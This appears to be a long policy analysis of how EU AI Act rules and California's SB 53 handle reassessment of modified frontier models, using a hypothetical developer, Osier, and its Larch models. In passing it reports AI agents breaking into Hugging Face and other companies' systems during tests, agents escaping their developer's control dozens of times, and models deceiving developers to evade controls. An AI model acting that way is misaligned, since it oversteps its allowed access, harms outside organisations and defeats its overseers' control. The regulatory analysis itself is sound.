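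Between full assessments, Osier runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points it chooses. It could define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or the tools the model can use. A sensible choice would be the end of each round of reinforcement learning. If the results are worrying, Osier must look more closely or repeat the full assessment. The Code does not set a minimum frequency, but Osier must justify its trigger points in a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

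Osier records the full assessment in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report describes the versions on sale, the test results and the reasons for accepting the risks. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. For example, Osier might write that the risk of cyberattack is acceptable as long as Larch solves fewer than 10% of a set of hard hacking tasks. If a later version solves 15%, that justification no longer applies, and the AI Office can hold Osier to its own limit.

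The AI Office should receive the report by the day of release. If the Office believes Osier is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 working days for the full one. Osier does not need the Office's approval to release the model.

After release, Osier must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risks. The European Commission lists examples of such grounds in the Code:

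- a condition that the provider named in the report has come about;
- the model's capabilities, behaviour or access to tools have changed materially, for instance through further post-training or more computing power per answer;
- people use the model, or build it into systems, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new evidence or better test methods suggest that the old assessment was materially wrong.

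Several of these grounds can apply when the weights have not changed. If Osier learned that Wick's agent had made Larch 1.2 far better at hacking, it would have to reconsider its assessment. The rule for changed capabilities also looks stricter than Google DeepMind's two-part condition, because a material change in capability is sufficient grounds by itself.

If Osier deliberately changes the model and puts the result on the market, it must finish a new full assessment and an updated report before release. It can reuse the parts of the old assessment that still apply. If something else triggers the reassessment, such as an incident, Osier has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish both. The AI Office must receive the updated report within five working days of Osier's final internal approval, although the 15-day extension can also apply here.

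Osier still decides whether a change is material, so it could call the short round of training behind Larch 1.1 immaterial and release that version without updating its report. But a signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report, based on a full assessment, at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. This limits how long such a change can go unreported. If Osier reported on Larch 1.0 on 1 March and released Larch 1.1 on 1 June, the next report would be due by 1 September, however small the change.

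Osier can skip the six-monthly update in three cases: if the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (the tools and access it has) have not changed since the last report; if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one Osier has already assessed; or if Osier will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.

### Similarly safe or safer models

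Appendix 2 of the Code is meant to spare providers a full set of tests for models that add little risk. The provider starts with a safe reference model, usually one that has passed the full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can also serve, even without an assessment under these rules. In both cases, the provider must know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

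A second model counts as similarly safe or safer for a particular risk if it meets three conditions. The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The provider also knows of no other difference, such as in safeguards or access to tools, that could be expected to materially increase the risk.

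The provider of such a model doesn't have to use outside evaluators to assess it or give outside researchers free access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the six-monthly updates also stop. The provider doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report either. It must still assess the model internally, report to the AI Office, run the lighter evaluations and monitor the model in use.

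Suppose that Larch 1.0 and Larch 1.2 are both safe reference models, and that Osier's lightweight tests give these scores out of 100.

| Test | Larch 1.0 (public weights) | Larch 1.2 (Osier's servers only) | Larch Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70 | 70 | 58 |
| Hacking | 36 | 52 | 45 |

Larch Mini scores below its teacher, Larch 1.2, on both tests. If Osier keeps Mini on its own servers with the same safeguards, Mini probably qualifies for both risks. This holds whether Mini is legally a separate model or another version of Larch, because the Code compares individual versions.

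The result changes if Osier publishes Mini's weights. Anyone could then remove its safeguards, and the Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes both the release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards. Larch 1.2 would no longer be a suitable reference. Larch 1.0 would be better because its weights are already public, but Mini scores nine points higher at hacking. Compared with Larch 1.0, Mini could therefore qualify on biological weapons but not on cyberattack, and Osier would have to find outside evaluators for its hacking tests.

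If Osier had assessed Larch 1.2 against Larch 1.0 before release, Larch 1.2 would not have qualified as similarly safe for cyberattack, because a 16-point gain at hacking is hard to call minor. The change was also deliberate and material, so it would have required a full assessment before release. Osier might still have treated Larch 1.2 as similarly safe for biological weapons and skipped outside testing for that risk.

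This rule is sensible for a weaker model with the same safeguards. But it relies on lightweight benchmarks, which may miss an unusual ability, and it exempts the provider from outside tests that might have found it. Small gains could also add up, as they did in Osier's four updates of 20%, because a similarly safe model that completes its own lighter assessment seems to qualify as the next reference model. The Code does not explicitly require a provider to compare later models with the original reference model. It does require a safety margin for uncertain comparisons, which should help, but the provider chooses its size.

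A reference model can lose its status, for instance if a new test shows that it is more dangerous than its developer thought. The provider then has six months to find another reference or do the work it had skipped. If Osier discovered such a problem in Larch 1.2 on 1 March, Mini could remain on sale without outside testing until 1 September. The discovery might also be grounds for updating Mini's report within a reasonable time, which should be less than six months if the problem is serious.

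### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May. For EU purposes, it is the public summary of a fuller safety framework, and OpenAI Ireland is the provider responsible for following the Code. In several places, OpenAI promises less in the summary than the Code requires.

| | Code of Practice, July 2025 | OpenAI's framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Send the AI Office an updated report | Decide whether to update the report |
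| Exception for an unchanged model | No change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | No material change in capabilities |
| Exception for a coming release | The provider will market a more capable model in less than a month | OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month |
| Exception for a similar model | Similarly safe or safer for each identified risk | Similarly safe or safer under Appendix 2.2 |

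The word "materially" loosens the exception for an unchanged model. The six-monthly rule is useful largely because it covers changes too small to require an immediate update. If Osier used OpenAI's wording and judged the gain in Larch 1.1 immaterial, it could skip the update in June and again in September. But OpenAI compares the model with its state at the last update, so several small gains could eventually add up to a material one.

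OpenAI's version of this exception also leaves out propensities and affordances. A model could become more deceptive, or gain access to new tools, without itself becoming more capable. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, so it does take such changes seriously. Elsewhere, its framework lists riskier use or integration of a model as a possible reason for an update. But if no one considered a change in behaviour serious enough for an immediate update, the six-monthly update could omit it too.

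The exception for a coming release spares a company from reporting on a model that will soon no longer be its best. The new model needs its own full assessment, so regulators still learn about the most capable one. However, the old model may stay on sale, and changes made to it since its last report could go unreported. The new model might also be more capable overall but worse at hacking than the one it replaces.

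A provider may also cancel a planned release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If a report on an older model had been due just before the cancellation, OpenAI could have skipped it in good faith, expecting the release to go ahead. The Code's wording is stricter because it requires the provider to put the new model on the market, but a provider deciding whether to skip a report still has to predict whether that will happen. Neither text specifies when a skipped update becomes due after a cancellation. The natural reading is that it is due immediately. If Osier instead waited for the next six-monthly date, a full year could pass between reports.

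OpenAI now releases models so quickly that the six-monthly deadline may rarely matter for its best model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and it needed a full assessment before release whether it legally counts as a new model or a materially changed version. The deadline matters more when a company keeps the same best model for a long time and makes small changes to it.

The exception for a similar model depends entirely on the comparison with the reference. If the benchmarks miss a dangerous ability, the provider has no six-monthly assessment in which to find it and need not publish a summary that might lead outsiders to question the comparison. OpenAI leaves out the condition that the model must qualify for each identified risk, though this may only be shorthand. A model that was similarly safe with respect to biological weapons but much better at hacking should not be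 exempt from the update.

OpenAI is also vaguer than the Code about testing between reports. The Code requires signatories to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, while OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run them and treats the release of an updated model as only a possible trigger. The Code also requires measurable risk levels for all four compulsory risks. OpenAI's summary contains none for manipulation, which the company considers better suited to monitoring after release. Without such a level, it is harder to judge whether an update has made the model dangerously persuasive.

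This does not prove that OpenAI breaks the Code, since its fuller framework may be stricter and it publishes system cards and addenda for many updates. As a signatory, OpenAI has also committed to the Code's wording, so it must still provide any report the Code requires, even though its summary uses looser terms.

### Companies that have not signed

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies and organisations that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Cursor, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek were not listed.

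A provider that has not signed the Code still has to evaluate its systemic-risk models and reduce their risks, because those duties come from Article 55 of the Act. It must show by other adequate means that it complies. The Code's six-monthly report and five-day deadline do not bind it directly, so it could argue for a different schedule, but the AI Office may still judge its compliance against the Code. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

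### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, require safeguards, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn of changes that a provider did not report.

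Incidents during testing soon became the main concern. Besides the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). A week earlier, a Commission spokesman had publicly raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this step as new in connection with specific incidents.

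In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The Code covers all three, but none directly concerns whether a provider reassessed a model after changing it. These accounts report no fine or recall.

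The AI Office may struggle to check such reassessments. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small team can easily notice a late six-monthly report but will find it much harder to show that an update the provider called immaterial was material.

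The investigation also raises the question of whether the AI Office has authority over testing before release. Some lawyers told the press that the Act's research exemption rules this out. If they are right, the Office may be unable to enforce the Code's provisions on development for a version that a company uses only in its own tests. It could still ask about released models. Under the Code, a serious incident involving one model can be grounds for reassessing a similar one, so a break-in by an unreleased version of Larch could oblige Osier to reassess the version already on sale.

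## California's SB 53: frontier models and substantial modifications

SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish reports about them, but lets the companies choose how to assess them. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the state Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, and the bill became law on 29 September. The duties took effect in January 2026. The statute sets out who has these duties in a series of linked definitions, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full.

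### From foundation model to frontier model

The chain of definitions begins with "foundation model", an AI model trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. Larch meets all three conditions. A model trained only on protein sequences might not qualify, however large or dangerous it was.

SB 53 defines an AI model as a "system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Read literally, this definition could cover Wick's agent, including its browser and stored notes. But other clauses refer to combining a model with "other software", so the better reading is that Wick has put software around a model. Wick has no duties either way because it trained nothing. The ambiguity would matter more if Osier built such an agent, because it is unclear whether adding tools alone can create a modified version of Larch.

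A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the first training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and any other "material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. Larch passed the threshold during its first run, which took 2 × 10^26 operations, so every later version is a frontier model too. Pell's fine-tuned copy of Larch 1.0 is probably one as well, because the compute used to train the original counts toward the copy's total.

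Larch Mini probably isn't a frontier model. SB 53 does not mention the compute used to generate training data, but even with that included, Mini's total is only 4.6 × 10^25 operations. To reach the threshold, Osier would also have to count the compute used to train Larch, the teacher model, on the theory that distillation is a modification of Larch. That reading is strained because Mini has its own weights and its own training run.

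### Frontier developers, large and small

Most of the duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person or company that has trained or started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough run. If Osier had planned a first run of 8 × 10^25 operations and another 3 × 10^25 of post-training, it would have been a frontier developer from the first day of training.

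Pell is not a frontier developer, because it used at most 6 × 10^21 operations, less than 1/16,000 of the number required. It therefore has no duties under SB 53, even though its copy of Larch can be a frontier model.

Osier still has some responsibility for what Pell might do. A large developer must manage "catastrophic risk", which includes foreseeable and material risks from deploying a model. Deployment includes making a model available for others to modify. Osier should therefore consider, before it publishes the weights, that someone may train Larch on software flaws, but it does not have to find and test Pell's version.

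SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on 16 July, describes an earlier draft that also covered a model's ability to "assist in" a cyberattack. Under the final text, a version of Larch that made human hackers much more effective, but could not carry out an attack by itself, would pose no catastrophic risk through cyberattack.

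A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. If Osier earned $450 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027, it would not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028, so it could release Larch 1.2 in December 2027 under the lighter rules. Money from investors is not revenue, so a new company could spend billions on training and still fall under the lighter rules.

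Soon after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that most of the law's requirements apply only above both the compute and revenue thresholds. Outside analysts estimated at the time that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations.

### A model trained by two firms

The definitions are hardest to apply when two firms share the training. Suppose a company called Sedge trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights. Another company, Burr, downloads the model and trains it with a further 2 × 10^25. The total is

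9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 operations,

which is above the threshold, although neither firm used that much itself.

Burr's model is probably a frontier model. The definition counts compute from the original training run, without specifying who carried it out, plus compute from modifications that "the developer" makes to "a preceding foundation model". Burr fits that description, and the phrase does not require the preceding model to be Burr's own. "The developer" could instead mean one company throughout, so that only one company's compute counts. That reading has some force, but it would limit whose original run counts, and the text contains no such limit.

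Whether anyone is a frontier developer is a separate question. Sedge could be said to have begun training what became a frontier model, but it does not meet the second half of the definition because it stayed below the compute threshold and never intended to exceed it.

There is a stronger argument that Burr is a frontier developer. The definition refers to using enough computing power to meet the specifications for a frontier model, and those specifications include the original training run. Burr might therefore be treated as having "used" all 1.1 × 10^26 operations, including those that went into the Sedge weights it downloaded. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

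That argument would make part of the definition redundant. If inherited compute counted, anyone who trained a frontier model would meet the compute condition, and there would be no reason to add that "the person has used, or intends to use" that much. Courts usually try to give every phrase some effect. The bill's history also suggests that inherited compute does not count. The July draft covered anyone who had trained a foundation model "using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations, and lawmakers later added the separate condition about the person's own use.

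A second analysis titled *SB 53* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and dated 11 September, describes a frontier developer as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to" the necessary compute. Under this third interpretation, Burr would qualify if it owned a large enough cluster of chips, even if it used only a fraction of the cluster for this model. But the statute refers to use, not access, and its wording takes precedence over a committee's paraphrase.

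The most natural conclusion is that Burr has made a frontier model but neither firm is a frontier developer. Burr could then release the model without a transparency report, and neither firm would have to report a serious incident involving it. Under EU rules, Sedge would be responsible for its own model, which took well over 10^25 operations to train. Burr would still not be responsible for its modified model, because the modification used only 22% of the original compute.

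The result might differ if Sedge and Burr belonged to the same group. SB 53 combines the revenues of affiliated companies but has no such rule for compute. A group could therefore argue that two subsidiaries, each below the compute threshold, do not together count as a frontier developer. The state could respond that the parent company used the compute through its subsidiaries, and the instruction to interpret the law liberally would support that argument. The argument would be much weaker for independent firms.

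Cursor's Composer 2.5 shows how the two laws can treat a real modifier differently. Cursor attributes 85% of the model's compute to its own training. For that share to exceed 10^26 operations, Moonshot would have had to spend

10^26 × 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 operations

on the Kimi model underneath, or about 92 trillion tokens at Kimi's size. That would be an exceptionally long run. Cursor therefore probably counts as the provider of a new model under the EU's one-third test, but not as a frontier developer in California.

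### What counts as deployment

A frontier developer must publish its report before or when it "deploys" a model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It does not include giving someone access for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

If Osier gave Larch 1.2 to 20 security researchers for testing, no report would be due. This exemption is looser than Google DeepMind's exemption for trusted testers, which requires the company to first judge that the deployment would be low-risk. SB 53's exemption depends only on the purpose of the access, so Osier could share a very dangerous model with many evaluators without a report.

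An A/B test is harder to classify. Osier could argue that its trial of Larch 1.2 on a million users is a form of evaluation. But the users would be using the model as an ordinary product, most of them unaware of the test, so it is difficult to see evaluation as the primary purpose of their access. A cautious company would publish its report before the trial.

Use by Osier's staff is not deployment, because they are not third parties. In the earlier example, employees began using Larch 1.2 on day 40 and the public received it on day 100, so Osier could wait until day 100 to publish the transparency report. A model that a company shelves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, needs no report unless the company has already deployed it.

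Large developers must, however, send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose and report to the office. The July draft would have made these assessments public, but the final law makes them confidential and exempts them from public records requests.

### What each developer must do

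A company with $400 million in revenue can train a model as powerful as Larch and have far fewer duties than Osier would have as a large developer.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
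| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | No | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Civil penalty under the law itself | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic report lists the developer's website and contact method, the model's release date, supported languages and kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. It includes nothing about dangerous capabilities, so a smaller developer could comply in full without testing its model.

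A large developer must explain in its framework how it defines capability thresholds, assesses whether a model has reached them, applies the results when deciding whether to deploy, and uses outside evaluators. SB 53 does not require any particular test, set a threshold or make outside evaluation compulsory. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that developers only have to set out "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

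The framework nevertheless becomes enforceable once the company publishes it. If Osier promised to test every new version for hacking ability and then released Larch 1.2 untested, it would break the law. If it promised to test only versions with 50% more compute, Larch 1.2 would not need a test. This gives companies a reason to promise less, although they must publish and justify any material change to their framework within 30 days.

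SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish a report when it releases a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if the developer calls the model "not frontier", as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

### When is a model "substantially modified"?

SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", but it does not define the phrase. Each large developer must describe in its framework how it determines when a model has changed enough to require a new report. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also publish these reports, but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to disclose how they make that decision.

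A company's own test for substantial modification may not be final. Inside Global Tech's legal summary *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) describes developers as "defining" when a new report is necessary. But one clause of the statute requires developers to explain how they decide, and another separately requires a report for any substantially modified version. The Attorney General could therefore argue that Osier had substantially modified Larch even if the changes were not substantial under Osier's published test. Osier would reply that lawmakers had left the decision to developers, and could cite its published test as evidence of good faith.

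A court might look to another California law, AB 2013 of 2024, to interpret "substantial modification". According to a CalMatters bill digest, that law requires developers of generative AI to document their training data again when they release such a modification. The law defines the term as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. That definition would cover many more updates than a rule based on catastrophic risk, and a company could reasonably object that the two laws have different purposes.

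The phrase now affects only the publication of transparency reports. The July draft required developers to describe how they determined when a model was modified enough "to conduct additional assessments and publish a transparency report". The final text drops the reference to additional assessments. A large developer must still summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework, but if the framework did not call for a new one, the developer could rely on old results in its report on an updated model.

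The companies' existing policies suggest how differently they might apply the phrase. They wrote these rules to decide when a model needs reassessment or a new risk analysis, and SB 53 does not require them to use the same test for its transparency reports. The table applies each rule to Larch 1.2, assuming that its hacking score has risen from 36 to 52 since Larch 1.0, its biology score has not changed, and its total compute has grown by about 15%.

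| Possible test | What counts as enough change | Larch 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Meaningful new capabilities or a material gain that could also undermine the case for accepting the risks | Yes, if the hacking gain affects that case |
| Meta, April 2026 | Substantially more compute, or a crossed risk threshold; material gains from changes such as new tools also count | Yes if it crosses a threshold; otherwise unclear |
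| Anthropic's voluntary policy, July 2026 | "Significantly more capable" in biological and chemical weapons, misalignment or automated research | No, because the gain is in hacking |
| AB 2013 | A material change in functionality or performance | Yes |

Anthropic's voluntary test omits cyberattack, but that omission need not carry over to SB 53, because Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Compliance Framework*. Meta's rule is the most useful template for SB 53 in one respect, because it explicitly covers new tools. Google DeepMind's second condition fits the purpose of a transparency report less well. Larch 1.2 could be much better at hacking without undermining Osier's reasons for accepting the risk, and the public would still want to know.

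OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both California and the EU, but the May 2026 text gives criteria for updating a report only for models under EU law. Unless OpenAI explains elsewhere how it recognises a substantially modified model, this falls short of SB 53's requirements for a framework. The gap may make little practical difference at present, because OpenAI has published system cards or addenda even for modest updates. But OpenAI could stop doing so without notice, whereas it would have to justify a material change to a published rule.

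SB 53 does not specify a baseline either, so Osier could compare each of its four 20% updates with the version just before it, call none of them substantial, and never publish a new report.

### Why the scope is narrow

According to one of the law's findings, the legislature wanted to follow the most advanced models while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The committee's September analysis lists changes made after its July hearing to address the opposition's concerns. The revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million, the bill no longer covered models below the compute threshold, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Lawmakers also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

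*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the result and argues that states should agree on what counts as the frontier so that developers do not face a dozen different sets of rules. It cites, among other approaches, a Michigan bill with no compute threshold, which would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

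SB 53's narrow scope makes it easier to comply with, but the legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The law is also open to a criticism Governor Newsom made when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public false confidence.

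The July draft partly addressed this. It would have required the Attorney General to promptly send the legislature a proposal after finding that less wealthy developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could also have changed the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but not to include those companies. The final law instead gives the California Department of Technology an advisory role.

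By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the department must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The committee expected that more efficient training might reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous model, and noted that the department could propose criteria based on capability. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still lists which companies to cover among the decisions California faces in implementing the law.

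The review could settle Burr's case by stating whether inherited compute counts. But the department must prefer definitions that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. If Sedge had not published its figures, a rule that counted inherited compute would be hard to apply and hard to verify. The department must also aim its recommendations at models and developers "at the frontier", so the review is poorly suited to proposing rules for a small firm like Pell. The list of definitions to review does not include "substantially modified". Any change to the law would still have to come from the legislature.

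### Enforcement and the Hugging Face incident

Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalties in SB 53, and only from large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to publish its basic report would face no penalty under SB 53. The state might still be able to sue it under California's unfair competition law, which also covers unlawful business practices.

The first major incident after SB 53 took effect, an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to the state (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which for property means more than $1 billion of damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives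 the developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Under the July draft, a loss of control would have been reportable if it damaged someone's money or property. OpenAI would then probably have had to report the attack if Hugging Face had suffered any such damage. Incident reports matter for modified models because they can reveal a dangerous version that no transparency report covers. The agents in the attack ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, which needed no transparency report while the company used them only for its own research.

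Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated OpenAI anyway. He announced a subpoena to the company at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued it in mid-November. The suit accuses OpenAI of developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and obstructing the state's investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

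The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which is similar to breaking SB 53's rule that a large developer must follow its published framework. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state still has to prove these allegations, and the suit does not test what "substantially modified" means.

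According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom signed two bills on 9 September that set criteria for independent verification organisations and require a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. The laws could supply auditors for the kind of audit that lawmakers had removed from SB 53, but in Xinhua's account they regulate who may carry out audits and do not require frontier developers to commission them.

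### Federal pressure on the law

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides, or "preempts", it. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (December 2025) reported, weeks before SB 53 took effect, that President Trump had ordered a crackdown on state AI regulation. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so Congress is the more serious threat to SB 53.

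In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. SB 53 would be an obvious target. The White House and Congress were also discussing a deal to override some state AI laws in return for support on children's online safety. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported on 12 June that they had not agreed on a text.

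Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by October companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had set out. A voluntary framework does not displace SB 53. The state's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own rules on incident reports if the standard is at least as strict, but it cannot do the same for transparency reports. A developer that reported its incidents to the federal government would still have to publish a transparency report when it released a substantially modified model.

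## How much capability can be added below the compute thresholds

The EU's one-third rule and California's threshold of 10^26 operations are both based on the assumption that a modification which uses little compute changes a model little. This holds fairly well for broad knowledge, which a model mostly acquires in its first large training run, but poorly for mathematics and programming. Researchers have doubled a model's score on a hard mathematics test with less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute it takes to train a model of that size.

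### Four ways to save training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four techniques that produce a more capable model with the same training compute. They compare each with the EU AI Act and with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

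For fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos cite a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that it typically costs less than 1% of pre-training. They accept that it usually adapts a model to particular tasks without changing its general abilities, and ask how much fine-tuning would amount to retraining. They use a scaling law in which a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as compute C rises:

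loss ∝ C^(−0.15).

Loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they treat a 2% fall as the smallest improvement they can be confident of. This requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, which they round up to a 15% increase. They recommend that the US order count fine-tuning that uses more than this share of the original compute. By the same formula, a third more compute lowers the loss by about 4%. The calculation assumes that the extra training resembles the original training and, like Anthropic's combined score for effective compute, can hide a large gain in one area, such as hacking.

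Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing existing models, for example through distillation, can cut training compute by up to ten times. They have good evidence in reinforcement learning, where one model that learned from trained teachers needed 9.58 times fewer steps than a model trained from scratch. For language models, they rely partly on how much smaller student models are than the teachers they learn from. In their direct comparison, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. They also warn that a company could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student that falls below the threshold.

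Model expansion means adding new parameters to a trained model and training the larger model further. Pistillo and Villalobos report compute savings of 20% to 76%. The 76% figure comes from an image model. In the same experiment, the savings were 39% and 60% for two small language models. With a 60% saving, a developer that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, would get the performance that normally takes 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP. Most of these experiments used very small models, so the savings may not be as large near the legal thresholds.

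A developer can also make a model more capable without further training by using more compute each time it answers, letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^26. The benefit usually levels off after that, though it keeps growing for longer in mathematics and programming.

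| Technique | Estimated effect | Executive Order 14110 | EU rules since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Detectable general gain from about 15% more compute | Unclear whether it counted | Counts towards 10^25; an outsider normally becomes the provider above one third |
| Distillation and other reuse | Up to 10 times less training compute | Not addressed | Count the student's training and the generation of non-public data, but not the teacher's training |
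| Model expansion | 20% to 76% less training compute | Unclear whether it counted | Count the compute used, with no adjustment for the saving |
| More compute per answer | About 100 times less training compute, and more in mathematics and programming | Ignored | Ignored in the training total |

The paper *Beyond Training* (2026) likewise finds that existing compute thresholds impose no duties on the use of compute after training. The EU Code of Practice partly fills this gap, because signatories may have to reassess a model that is given more compute per answer.

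### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In the first well-documented cases, this took much less than a third of the compute used to train the original model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the pre-training compute. Epoch AI's earlier *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated about 20% for the closely related R1, so the figures are rough even for a well-known model.

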